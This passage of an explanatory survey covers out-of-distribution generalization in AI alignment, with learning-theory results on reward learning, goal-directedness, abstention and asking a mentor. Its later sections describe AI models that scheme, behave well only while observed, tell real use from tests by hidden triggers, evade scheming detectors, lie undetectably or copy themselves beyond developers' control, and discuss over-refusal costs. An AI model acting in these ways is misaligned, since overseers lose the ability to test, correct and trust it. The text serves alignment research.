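None of them takes much longer to describe than the simplest explanation does:

1. Any explanation (p, R) that fits contains enough information to produce π, by applying p to R. Describing π therefore takes at most a few more bits than describing the simplest such pair.
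2. Each absurd explanation takes only a few more bits than π itself.
3. Each is therefore within a small number of bits, c, of the simplest explanation.

A similar argument applies to the correct explanation. If we reverse the sign of the person's reward and make the planner treat every reward as its negative, the two reversals cancel and the behavior stays the same. Describing the reversals takes only a few extra bits, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

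Even a few bits could matter. If c is 10, a prior based on description length could favor the correct explanation over an absurd one by up to 1,024 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann also acknowledge that the result depends on the programming language, and that in some contrived languages the correct explanation would be the shortest.

They argue, but don't prove, that in any reasonable language the correct explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, in which case simplicity would favor the absurd ones. A correct explanation has to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so behavior alone doesn't seem to be enough to identify the correct explanation.

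People do infer each other's preferences, though, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Designers would need to give an AI system some of these assumptions. Asking people what they want doesn't remove this need, because their answers are also behavior, and using them requires an assumption about when people report their preferences accurately.

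### Optimizing a nearly correct reward

Suppose developers have enough good judgments to learn a reward R̂ that is close to the true reward R. The error of R̂ is the average of |R̂ − R| over transitions (moves from one state to the next) drawn from the training distribution D. A policy's regret is how far its average true reward per step falls short of the best possible. Whether a small error guarantees small regret depends on whether the limit on error or the limit on regret is set first.

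Let the environment and D be fixed, with every possible transition having probability at least p > 0 under D. Then for any L > 0, if a learned reward has error at most pL/2, every policy that is optimal for that reward has regret at most L.

1. A transition on which R̂ is wrong by e contributes at least p·e to the average error. R̂ is therefore wrong by at most ε/p on any transition.
2. The average reward of any policy under R̂ thus differs from its true average by at most ε/p.
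3. At worst, R̂ overrates the policy it selects by ε/p and underrates the best policy by ε/p. The regret is at most 2ε/p, which equals L.

If ε is fixed first, then however small it is, there are an environment, a distribution D and a learned reward with error at most ε whose optimal policy has the highest possible regret. For example, a robot chooses among rooms whose true rewards range from 0 to 1. A room with true reward 0 makes up 0.05 percent of the training data, and R̂ assigns it a reward of 2 but is correct for every other room. The average error is then 0.0005 × 2 = 0.001, but the robot moves into the worthless room and earns 0 per step instead of 1. For the formula to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the error would have to be below 0.000025. If the room never appeared in training, no error level would be low enough.

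Limiting the optimization gives some protection. If no transition is more than k times as frequent under a policy as it is in D, then R̂'s estimate of the policy's average reward is off by at most kε. With k = 10 and ε = 0.001, that bound is 0.01. For the robot in the worthless room, k is about 2,000. k works like the inverse of the weight ratio, but here the optimizer influences the test distribution and tends to choose transitions whose reward R̂ overestimates. A small k prevents this, but it also excludes good policies that behave very differently from the training data.

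### Defining what it is to have a goal

Saying that an agent "pursues the wrong goal" presupposes that it has a goal. Under the simplest definition, a system has a goal if its behavior is optimal for some reward function. Every system meets this definition, because any behavior is optimal for a reward function that rewards exactly that behavior. A useful definition has to exclude such reward functions.

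Langosco and colleagues identify goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of a path through an environment. The "agent" explanation assumes that the system is trying to reach one of a list of plausible goals, while the "device" explanation assumes that it follows some fixed policy with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the test reward is low but the agent explanation makes the observed paths more probable on average than the device explanation does. In a small grid where any square could be the goal, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a probability above 0.999 of being an agent. A policy that had memorized a route and got lost from a new starting point had a probability of 0.07. The method needs a list of possible goals with prior probabilities, and the calculation becomes infeasible in large environments.

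*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) replaces the two explanations with two methods of generating policies. The first picks a policy at random, and the second picks a reward function at random and then a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's score is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first.

For example, a corridor of ten squares with a choice of left or right on each has 1,024 possible policies. Suppose the reward is on one randomly chosen square and the second method always picks an optimal policy. "Always go right" is optimal only if the reward is at the right-hand end, which has probability 0.1, so its score is 0.1 × 1,024, or about 102. A policy that goes left from the first five squares and right from the others is not optimal for any position of the reward, so it scores 0.

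*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how well one can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it optimizes a utility function. The utility function can depend on the states of the environment but not on the system's actions, because otherwise any system could be described as optimizing a reward for "doing what this system does". The restriction doesn't rule out such a reward if the states record the actions.

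*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the model did no better than random. A model that can measure blocks accurately but doesn't measure them when building a tower would score below 1. The score measures commitment to an assigned goal, so a low score doesn't show whether the model was pursuing a different one.

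Vanessa Kosoy, who co-developed infra-Bayesianism, measures goal-directedness by how much a goal simplifies the description of behavior. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well by them satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

Here C is a complexity measure that counts both description length and the computation required. D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far the beliefs ζ depart from a standard simplicity prior ζ₀. Suppose the utility function takes 100 bits, the beliefs take 200, and the simplest policy that does as well takes 1,000. Then g is 700. If the utility function instead encodes the policy move by move, it takes about 1,000 bits, and g is zero or less.

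Kosoy first thought that the measure had to count computation as well as description length, because "take the best policy for U and ζ" is a short description of a policy however much computation it takes to run. Kosoy later corrected this with a version that uses description length alone. In both versions, the policy "always press right" has almost no goal-directed intelligence because it is so simple, though the trained CoinRun agents also timed their jumps and avoided enemies.

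Kosoy conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent agent has an essentially unique goal, meaning that if two pairs of beliefs and utility function both explain its behavior, optimizing one utility function also does well under the other. This would limit Armstrong and Mindermann's result for capable agents. Kosoy later judged the formal statement probably false but thought a different version might hold. The discussion of *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, an overview of a related research program, includes a counterexample to another proposed link between behavior and utility. If the utility is set to zero after some action that the policy never takes, the policy remains optimal.

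For a system such as a mouse brain, it may be unclear what kind of thing a final goal would be. *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* suggests starting from intelligence instead, defined as a tendency to achieve things that are useful for almost any goal, such as acquiring energy. Researchers would then compare equally intelligent agents and look for other differences that matter, which may or may not look like goals. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and one that makes staples might acquire energy in the same way and differ only in what they finally produce.

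### Whether the definition is needed

None of these definitions is needed to state the requirement that a goal extrapolates correctly. Let R be the reward the developers intend and D′ the distribution of environments in which they will use the system. The requirement is that the system's average regret under R, over environments drawn from D′, is at most ε, and it does not refer to what the system is trying to do.

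There is a strong case for stopping there. Harm comes from what a system does, and the regret condition applies whether the system has one goal, no goal, or an actor and critic that have learned different goals. It doesn't require deciding whether the CoinRun agents had the goal of reaching the right-hand end or merely a habit of running right. The condition also covers "be helpful while observed" if D′ includes situations in which nobody is observing the system.

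One objection is that the condition puts an agent that falls into lava in the same category of failure as one that skillfully does the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues argue that the second may be far more dangerous, because a capable agent can reach much worse states. But if R assigns those states a low enough value, the regret already reflects the difference in danger.

Goals are more useful for prediction. "Move right" and "move to the wall" fitted the CoinRun agents' behavior equally well until the researchers made the wall permeable, and then the two hypotheses predicted different behavior. Developers could use a good hypothesis about a system's goal to choose which situations to test next and to predict what the system will do in situations they can't test. But the hypothesis is still a rule inferred from limited evidence, and "move right until nobody is checking" fits the same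 114 cases. Evidence from inside the network might help separate such hypotheses, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes applying its measure to a network's internal states for this purpose.

The regret condition requires a definition of the developers' goal, since R must have a value in every situation that D′ contains. This is easy in CoinRun, because reaching the coin means the same thing wherever the coin is placed. For "be helpful", someone has to decide what counts as helpful in situations that no person has yet judged, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that observing people's behavior cannot determine this without further assumptions.

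## Learners that abstain, ask for help or test for shift

The guarantees discussed so far mostly apply to learners that have to respond to every input, however unfamiliar. A learner that can abstain, ask for help, or report that the inputs have changed doesn't have to guess right about unfamiliar inputs, as long as it recognizes them.

### Minesweeper learning

Aaronson announced in his post *OpenAI!* (2022) that he would spend a year at OpenAI, and listed projects he might work on, including a theory of learning where "making the wrong query might kill you". He called this "Minesweeper learning" in a talk later that year, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*.

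In the game Minesweeper, some squares of a grid hide mines. Uncovering a mine ends the game, and uncovering any other square reveals how many of its neighbors hide mines. If an uncovered square shows 1 and has only one covered neighbor, that neighbor must hide a mine. If another uncovered square also shows 1 and touches the same mine, all its other covered neighbors are safe, and uncovering them gives the player more numbers to reason from. The player can keep finding safe squares this way until they win or have to guess.

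Aaronson notes that playing Minesweeper optimally is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient method that works on every board. He knew of no results about typical boards and no useful bound on the chance that a perfect player wins.

A learner can't reliably avoid irreversible mistakes without some information about actions it hasn't tried. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem that lacks such information. One action leads to a reward of 1 forever, the other to a reward of 0 forever, and nothing indicates which is which. In one of the two possible worlds, any learner has at least an even chance of choosing wrongly, and it can't use what it learns from the mistake.

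If nearby situations have similar rewards, a learner can explore outward from what it knows. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a theorem of this kind that he proved with Sarah Liaw. A trained agent can follow its learned policy or take a safe fallback action worth 0. Following the policy gives a positive reward in familiar situations but can be arbitrarily bad in unfamiliar ones. The agent can measure how far a situation is from familiar ones, and the reward can't change faster than a fixed rate as that distance grows. If the reward is 1 in a familiar situation and can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, the reward at a distance of 1.1 is at least −0.1, so trying the policy there is at most 0.1 worse than the fallback. The agent explores the nearer situations, stops using the policy where it has proved harmful, and always abstains far away. Its average shortfall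 from the best possible choices goes to zero if situations are drawn independently from one distribution.

### Knowing what it knows

In *Knows What It Knows* (2008), Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh defined a learner that can abstain. Inputs arrive one at a time, in any order and from any source. For each input, the learner either predicts the answer or outputs "I don't know" and is then shown the correct answer. With high probability, every prediction must be accurate, and there must be a limit on how many times the learner outputs "I don't know".

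For a finite class H that contains the true rule, a simple algorithm meets this standard. It keeps every rule that fits the answers so far, predicts when they all agree, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It then receives the correct answer, which eliminates at least one rule, so it outputs "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times. In the cat-and-dog example, the class contains x and x XOR y. Whichever rule is listed first, the learner answers for every photo with a red pixel, outputs "I don't know" at the first yellow one, and is right from then on.

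The limit is high for large classes, even when a learner that is allowed to make mistakes would make few. Suppose each rule in H outputs 1 on a single input of its own and 0 everywhere else. With 2^20 rules, the learner may have to say "I don't know" more than a million times, because each answer may eliminate only one rule. A learner that has to predict every time, and sees the correct answer afterwards, could follow the majority of the remaining rules. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most 20 mistakes. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the smallest number of mistakes that any learner can guarantee in this second setting.

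For infinite classes, the number of abstentions may have no limit. For example, suppose the learner is trying to identify an interval on a line and knows that 3 is inside it and 4 is outside. An adversary can keep choosing points between the largest known inside point and the smallest known outside point, and the learner will never be sure of the answer for the next one. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, avoid this problem by letting the learner see the test inputs, without their labels, before it decides which ones to answer.

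### Refusing individual inputs

The Rejectron algorithm takes n labeled examples from the training distribution D and n unlabeled inputs from the test distribution D′, which can be any distribution. It returns a rule h and a set of inputs on which it will use h. The true rule must be in the hypothesis class and stay the same between training and testing.

1. Find a rule h that fits the training examples.
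2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
3. If there is one, refuse every input on which the two disagree, and search again among the test inputs that remain.
4. Stop when no such rule exists.

The true rule is always one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs it still answers, the search would find the true rule or a candidate that disagrees with h on even more of them, and the algorithm would continue. The algorithm never refuses a training example, so it rarely refuses new inputs from D. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

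For a class of VC dimension d, set

ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then misclassifies at most a fraction 2ε of inputs from D′ and refuses at most a fraction ε of inputs from D. For the rectangles of the medium-build example, with δ = 0.01 and 100,000 examples of each kind, these limits are about 13 percent and 6 percent. Reducing them to 2 percent and 1 percent takes about 5.2 million examples of each kind. A better algorithm could not help much, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some classes require on the order of d/ε² examples, compared with roughly d/ε when D′ equals D.

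Suppose 30 percent of the test photos have a yellow pixel. Whichever rule h the learner starts with, the other rule agrees with it on every training photo and disagrees on every yellow-pixel photo. Rejectron therefore refuses to classify those 30 percent and classifies the rest correctly. On a test set made up entirely of yellow-pixel photos, where the discrepancy bound gives no useful guarantee, Rejectron guarantees few errors, but only by refusing every photo. The theorem puts no fixed limit on the refusal rate under D′, which can exceed the rate under D by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions.

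Seeing the test inputs before choosing which to refuse also protects a learner against an adversary who finds one mistake and repeats it. A spammer who discovers an image that a filter misclassifies can send thousands of copies. A learner that chose in advance what to refuse would get all of them wrong, but Rejectron can detect a cluster of test inputs on which its classifier disagrees with another rule that fits the training data well. In an experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case and capitals. The simplest version of a related algorithm refused mostly capitals and was highly accurate on the letters it accepted.

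Step 2 may take a lot of computation, however. It requires finding the rule with the fewest errors on an artificial dataset, which may have no perfect fit, and this is NP-hard in general even for half-spaces. Also, if the best rule in the class is wrong about a share η of inputs under both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee a total of errors and refusals smaller than about √η, which is on the order of 10 percent for η = 0.01.

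### Testing a whole batch

Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan proposed a more modest standard in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023). The learner again gets labeled examples from D and unlabeled inputs from D′, but it accepts or rejects the whole test distribution instead of refusing individual inputs. If it accepts, the rule it returns must have low error on D′, with high probability. It must accept when the inputs from D′ have the same distribution as those from D, so it can't reject everything.

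This standard allows efficient algorithms in cases where nobody knew of any without strong assumptions about D′. They work for half-spaces, intersections of half-spaces and decision trees, as long as the training inputs follow a bell curve in every direction or consist of independent fair coin flips. One of the main techniques compares the moments of the test inputs with those of the training distribution. Moments are averages of products of a few features. If enough of them match, the test inputs can't be concentrated where rules that fit the training data well disagree.

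A learner that meets this standard has to reject the yellow-pixel photos. As with the odd and even points in the domain adaptation theorem, any classifier it returns is wrong about at least half of them under one of the two possible rules. If its allowed failure probability is 1 percent in each case, it can accept at most 2 percent of the time. If 30 percent of the batch is yellow-pixel photos and the error must be below 15 percent, the learner still has to reject the entire batch, although Rejectron would answer 70 percent of it. The learner may also reject a batch that differs from training in some harmless way, because it is only required to accept when the distributions match exactly.

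Neither method helps a system that has to act on each input as it arrives. The system can use them to find out that conditions have changed, but only from inputs it has already acted on.

### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that acts as inputs arrive and can't undo its worst mistakes. Its payoff at each of T steps is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The objective is the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps and almost no chance of surviving 10,000.

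The agent never sees its payoffs, because in practice people observe whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. Instead, it can ask a mentor, who shows what action they would take. Regret is the mentor's probability of surviving all T steps minus the agent's. The aim is for both total regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

Access to a mentor does not by itself keep an agent safe. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own correct action, unrelated to the others. An agent that takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions must guess in at least 90 percent of the sections. Suppose also that a wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. If the agent is wrong in half of the sections where it must guess, it takes that risk about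 450,000 times, and its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly survive. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, without a restriction on the mentor's policy, every algorithm that asks on a vanishing share of steps can fail in this way.

They therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class of finite VC dimension, with inputs that are not too concentrated, or to one of finite Littlestone dimension. They also assume what they call local generalization. Let μ(x, a) be the payoff of action a for input x, and π(x) the mentor's action. Then for any two inputs,

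|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

Local generalization means that the action the mentor would take in a similar situation is nearly as safe in the current one as the action the mentor would take there. The algorithm uses a standard online learning method that keeps weights on the possible policies, updates them after occasional random questions to the mentor, and proposes an action. The agent takes that action only if the mentor has already chosen it for some input within a set distance r of the current one. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The online method limits how many times the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and local generalization limits the loss from each departure to L·r.

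With the distance chosen well, and n numbers describing each input, regret is at most of the order

(dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

where d is the VC dimension and σ measures how spread out the inputs are. The number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from a logarithm and a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs lie. For a million steps, the powers of T alone give:

| Numbers describing each input (n) | Factor in the regret bound | Share of steps with a question |
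|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 97% |

These growth rates show how quickly the guarantee weakens, though they are not predictions. To recognize every situation as familiar, the agent must already have asked a question near each point of an n-dimensional space, and the number of questions required grows exponentially with n. The algorithm also needs a lot of computation, because it tracks a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class. With n = 1, d = 4 and a million steps, the bound on the list's length is about 3 × 10^22.

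The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that earn rewards as well as avoiding catastrophe, and whose actions change the situations they meet later. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Part of any shortfall comes from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have, and the rest from acting worse within them. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe well enough in the earlier sense limits both parts, so it needs no modification. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment where errors can be permanent. The bound on queries also improves, to about 53 percent of steps in a run of a million for n = 10, but by the same formula it would take about 10^44 steps to bring that share down to 1 percent. The researchers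 say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest a set of initial examples could reduce the number of queries.

### A pessimistic Bayesian agent

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) uses a prior instead of the distances that Plaut and his coauthors use. Their agent collects the most probable models of the world until their combined probability passes a threshold, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. A higher threshold makes the agent keep more models and become more pessimistic. Bengio and colleagues' bound on harm also relies on keeping every credible theory. Because a pessimistic agent would rarely explore on its own, Cohen and Hutter's agent sometimes defers to a mentor.

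Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause any event of a kind that has never happened before. Its designers don't have to specify which events worry them, which is attractive for alignment because nobody can list every possible disaster in advance.

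However, the true model of the world has to be among those the agent considers, and updating the probabilities of so many models is infeasible in complex environments. Plaut and colleagues also point out that the reward guarantee compares agent and mentor from whatever situation the agent has already reached. By that standard, an agent that has entered Hell is doing as well as possible, since nothing it does there makes a difference. Their own definition of regret counts the mistake of entering Hell, as does a 2019 result by Kosoy that they describe. Kosoy's result shows that an agent can outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but it assumes a finite number of possible situations.

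### Training during deployment

Developers could also accept some mistakes and keep training the system after release. When it gets a new kind of input wrong, someone corrects it and the correction becomes a training example. The majority-vote learner shows why this can work, since it makes at most 20 mistakes when choosing among a million rules, wherever the inputs come from. In the pixel example it makes at most one mistake. It may misclassify the first photo with a yellow pixel, but the correction eliminates x XOR y.

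This guarantee limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen or how bad they are, so it requires a low-stakes situation. Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that all that matters is average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Restaurant recommendations meet this condition because twenty bad ones do little harm. The condition fails if a few mistakes could delete a hospital's records, or if a single action could stop the training itself, for example if a system copied itself to computers its developers don't control.

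Corrections also depend on someone noticing the mistakes. If people check a random 1 percent of decisions, the upper bound on expected mistakes rises 100-fold, from 20 to 2,000, by a theorem that Plaut and colleagues prove for online learners. The proof requires the choice of which decisions to check to be independent of the system's actions. A system that follows the rule "be helpful while observed" violates this requirement if it can tell which decisions people will check. It then behaves well whenever a correction is possible, so continued training never eliminates the rule.

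### Whether anyone can compute the number of mistakes

Developers who plan to tolerate mistakes will want to know in advance how many to expect. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that this may be impossible. They treat a language model answering a forbidden request as an online learner that builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model makes a mistake when it departs from the safest response it could give. No learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses.

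Spelda and Stritecky then use a theorem by Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein, which shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension of every class to within a constant factor, even when the class is written out in full as a table of zeros and ones. The theorem assumes that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve, even for algorithms that make random choices. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that the safety of a model's responses can be unpredictable. They also see a benefit, because attackers who lack access to the safe responses can't calculate how to break the model's alignment either.

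The theorem rules out only an efficient method that works for every class, and many particular classes are easy. For example, the class in which each rule outputs 1 on only one input has Littlestone dimension 1, however many rules it contains. The theorem does not show that a real model's safe responses form one of the hard classes, just as the hardness of Minesweeper in general is little evidence that a typical board is hard.

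An upper bound is also easy to compute, because the Littlestone dimension of a class of N rules is at most log₂ N. A million safe responses give a bound of 20, but it is hard to tell whether the true dimension is close to 20 or much lower. For a real language model, the bigger obstacle is that nobody could write out the table.

Even knowing the exact dimension would not let developers predict how a model behaves. The dimension describes the best possible learner facing the worst possible sequence, with a correction after every step. A deployed model is not the best possible learner, and nobody corrects it halfway through an answer. If future requests resembled past ones, developers could estimate the rate of unsafe responses by testing a random sample, without computing any dimension. The obstacle to predicting failures is that the requests may change. Attackers don't need the dimension either.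 Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite automated searches that found text that makes models answer harmful requests.

### What caution costs

The biggest drawback of abstention is likely to be too many refusals. Rejectron refuses wherever well-fitting rules disagree, and a large neural network can represent a great many rules. For almost any new situation, it can represent "be helpful, except in situations like this one", which fits all the training data. A learner that considered every such rule would refuse in almost every new situation. Accordingly, the bound becomes vacuous when the VC dimension is comparable to the number of examples. To be useful, the learner has to exclude most grue-like rules before it starts, which again requires an inductive bias.

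Refusals can also do harm. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method to classify faces if the training photos underrepresent people with dark skin, since the refusals would fall mostly on those people. In other settings, declining to act is itself unsafe. A surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation, so someone has to supply a fallback that works.

The evidence from current models is more encouraging. Plaut reports an experiment in which 12 language models were given 144 simulated tasks using tools such as web browsers. Adding instructions to quit in risky situations raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. But another language model assigned the scores. The experiment also did not test instructions that mention safety without mentioning quitting, so the ability to quit may not have caused the improvement.

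A mentor brings other risks. The guarantees compare the agent with the mentor, so if the mentor has a 10 percent chance of disaster, the agent may have at least that chance too. Local generalization also spreads the mentor's errors, because the agent repeats a wrong answer in every similar case without asking again. If human mentors prefer flattering answers, an agent that imitates them perfectly still has zero regret. Plaut concedes that asking for help could become impractical when one person supervises many agents, and that a misaligned agent would avoid asking. He answers the second objection by saying that the method is meant for training, where designers can give an agent a reason to ask by making it uncertain about its objective. That works only if the habit of asking generalizes beyond training, and the same training data would also fit a policy of asking for help only while observed.

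The grue problem returns most directly in the similarity measure. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimeters wide. The spots normally carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimeters, a suitable measure would have to place them far apart. The agent needs accurate distances under some description of situations that makes local generalization true, but it doesn't need to know that description.

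In the pixel example, two photos that differ only in the top-left pixel are almost identical by any ordinary measure. An agent using such a measure would treat the yellow-pixel photo as familiar and answer without asking. This is harmless if the true rule is x and the agent has learned x, but not if the agent has learned x XOR y. A measure that gave great weight to that pixel would make the agent ask, but the measure's designer would need to know in advance that the pixel mattered. The same problem arises with two situations that differ only in whether anyone is watching.

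Experiments with CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin, show how hard it is to detect this kind of shift. Plaut describes agents that could hand control to an expert when something seemed unfamiliar. Several established detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random, perhaps because a small coin in a new place is a much subtler change than those they were designed to detect. Two simple methods did best, with only moderate success. One asked for help when the agent had no strongly preferred move. The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, so agents that took longer were more likely to get help. This second method works only because running past the coin does no damage in CoinRun, whereas an agent that did harm while pursuing the wrong goal might do it before asking for help.

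## Why theorists call the problem central and hard

Scott Aaronson's first lists of problems for his AI safety work did not include a theory of OOD generalization. In June 2022, shortly before starting a year at OpenAI, he named three projects he might take on: a theory of learning in dangerous environments, what it means to explain a network's output, and how weaker agents could check stronger ones. In a lecture that November, he went through eight approaches to aligning a powerful AI and three projects of his own: watermarking the text that models write, hiding an off switch in a model's weights, and Minesweeper learning.

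The problem did come up in the lecture under other names. One of the eight approaches was to train an AI on the world's stories and fables and let it generalize about good and evil. Another was to look inside networks for signs of lying, and Aaronson said nobody knew whether the result of one promising experiment would generalize.

By May 2023, Aaronson had put "theory of out-of-distribution generalization" last of seven items on a slide about where near-term progress on alignment was possible. In the same slides he advised people to start wherever they could make progress, whatever their worry, so he was listing the problem as approachable, not ranking it by importance. He gave no ranking in a long 2023 interview on the AXRP podcast either. He told the host, Daniel Filan, that a problem has to be tractable as well as important and that much of the potential for near-term progress lay in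 interpretability, but did not mention OOD generalization.

The claim that the problem is central came later. In October 2025, Aaronson told a workshop run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that "from a certain perspective" the alignment problem "is a problem of OOD generalization". The talk covered about half a dozen topics, and in discussing another, he asked whether formalizing "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" isn't 90 percent of the problem. Aaronson and colleagues put the claim more strongly in their 2026 sparsity paper, where they call OOD generalization a central problem in machine learning, including AI alignment.

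### The AISI agenda

AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* similarly argues that a model's inductive biases, rather than its training loss, determine how it will act, because many functions fit the same training data and deployment always brings new kinds of input.

The agenda turns this into research questions, including:

- Which choices of training algorithm or architecture do most to tilt a model toward helpful rather than deceptive behavior?
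- What is the simplest artificial setting in which an OOD failure is the most probable way for a network to generalize?
- How fast can a model lose its safety training during further fine-tuning, and can theory give an upper limit?
- Does some measurable statistic rise when a model is hiding a goal, and could researchers forecast at what scale it will rise?
- Is there a prior that favors simple hypotheses and also lets an agent plan in a feasible amount of time?

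Language models have several known OOD failures, such as the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't answer questions that require "B is A". AISI objects that most explanations of these failures, such as that the model relied on a brittle shortcut, are after-the-fact stories that could not have predicted them.

### The argument that alignment is an OOD problem

Aaronson's argument in the 2025 talk can be set out as four premises:

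1. Any model that a reputable company releases will have behaved well in testing.
2. A model that means what it says and a model that is only waiting for its chance both behave well in testing.
3. Deployment differs from testing in ways that the model can detect.
4. No theorem settles which of the two models the company has released.

If all four are true, then we still don't know how a model will generalize on the day it is released. The argument implies that good test results and the theorems we have can't rule out that the model will act against its users, but it doesn't imply that this is likely.

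Developers may misjudge an AI's behavior in testing, so behavior that looks good there may not be. In an essay on how to give AI systems safe motivations, Carlsmith points out that an AI may take many complicated actions in a field its developers don't understand, or tell lies they can't detect. If they reward a lie, the error is in the training data, and a perfect theory of OOD generalization would only guarantee that the model keeps lying in new situations. AISI likewise lists a badly specified reward and failures of human oversight as ways alignment can fail, separate from changes in the input distribution. So "alignment is an OOD problem" is too broad, though it describes well the part of the problem that remains once developers can judge behavior correctly in testing.

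### Telling sincere models from strategic ones

The claim that both kinds of model look alike in testing assumes that the strategic one is competent. In 2023, Aaronson told Filan that he expected the ability to deceive to develop gradually, like other abilities, with clumsy attempts long before successful ones. He gave the example of a language model that was asked for a sorting program that treated the number five differently, in a way that a reader of the code wouldn't notice. The model wrote a condition named "not five". He added that if models went straight from harmless to secretly plotting, he would agree with the pessimists that the problem looked impossible.

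Early, clumsy attempts at scheming help only if developers respond to them well. Developers can use a scheming detector to validate a model or to train it. Carlsmith thinks both uses can select for schemers that hide better, but that training is much more likely to do so, and faster.

Suppose that 10 percent of the models a company trains are schemers, and that its detector catches 90 percent of them and never flags an honest model. If the company discards every flagged model and trains a new one from scratch, about 1.1 percent of the models that pass will be schemers, however many it discards. If it instead trains a flagged model until the detector no longer flags it, the model may learn to avoid whatever the detector responds to, and the 90 percent figure no longer applies.

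Discarding models also fails if the training method produces mostly schemers. If 99 percent of the models are schemers, about 91 percent of those that pass the same detector are too. The developers would need to change how they train, and to do that sensibly they would have to know what causes scheming.

### Telling a test from real use

Some differences between testing and deployment are impossible to disguise. Carlsmith mentions RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Developers can't show a model the factors, but a model that was shown them could check them with one multiplication. "Behave well until someone presents the factors of RSA-2048" is therefore a grue-like rule that passes every test anyone can currently build. Carlsmith makes the same point about less contrived cues. A world with a lot of new technology may be much harder to fake than to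 recognize as fake, even if the faker and the judge are equally intelligent.

Carlsmith calls a test of this sort a "fake rogue option". Developers try to convince an AI that it could seize power or escape, while making sure that it can't. If such tests worked reliably, they would solve much of the problem, because developers could observe dangerous behavior safely. Carlsmith doesn't think developers can count on them, since an AI smarter than its testers might see through the pretense and wait for a real opportunity. He suggests that developers might do better by directly altering the model's internal picture of the world instead of staging a fake opportunity. Adding random noise to a model's weights or activations may also reveal tendencies that it would otherwise hide.

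The more tests a strategic model faces, the more evaluation awareness it needs to avoid detection. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it judges a situation to be real, and it mistakes 10 percent of disguised tests for real use. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misbehaves in at least one of 50 tests is over 99 percent, so it could not hide for long by acting on its best guess.

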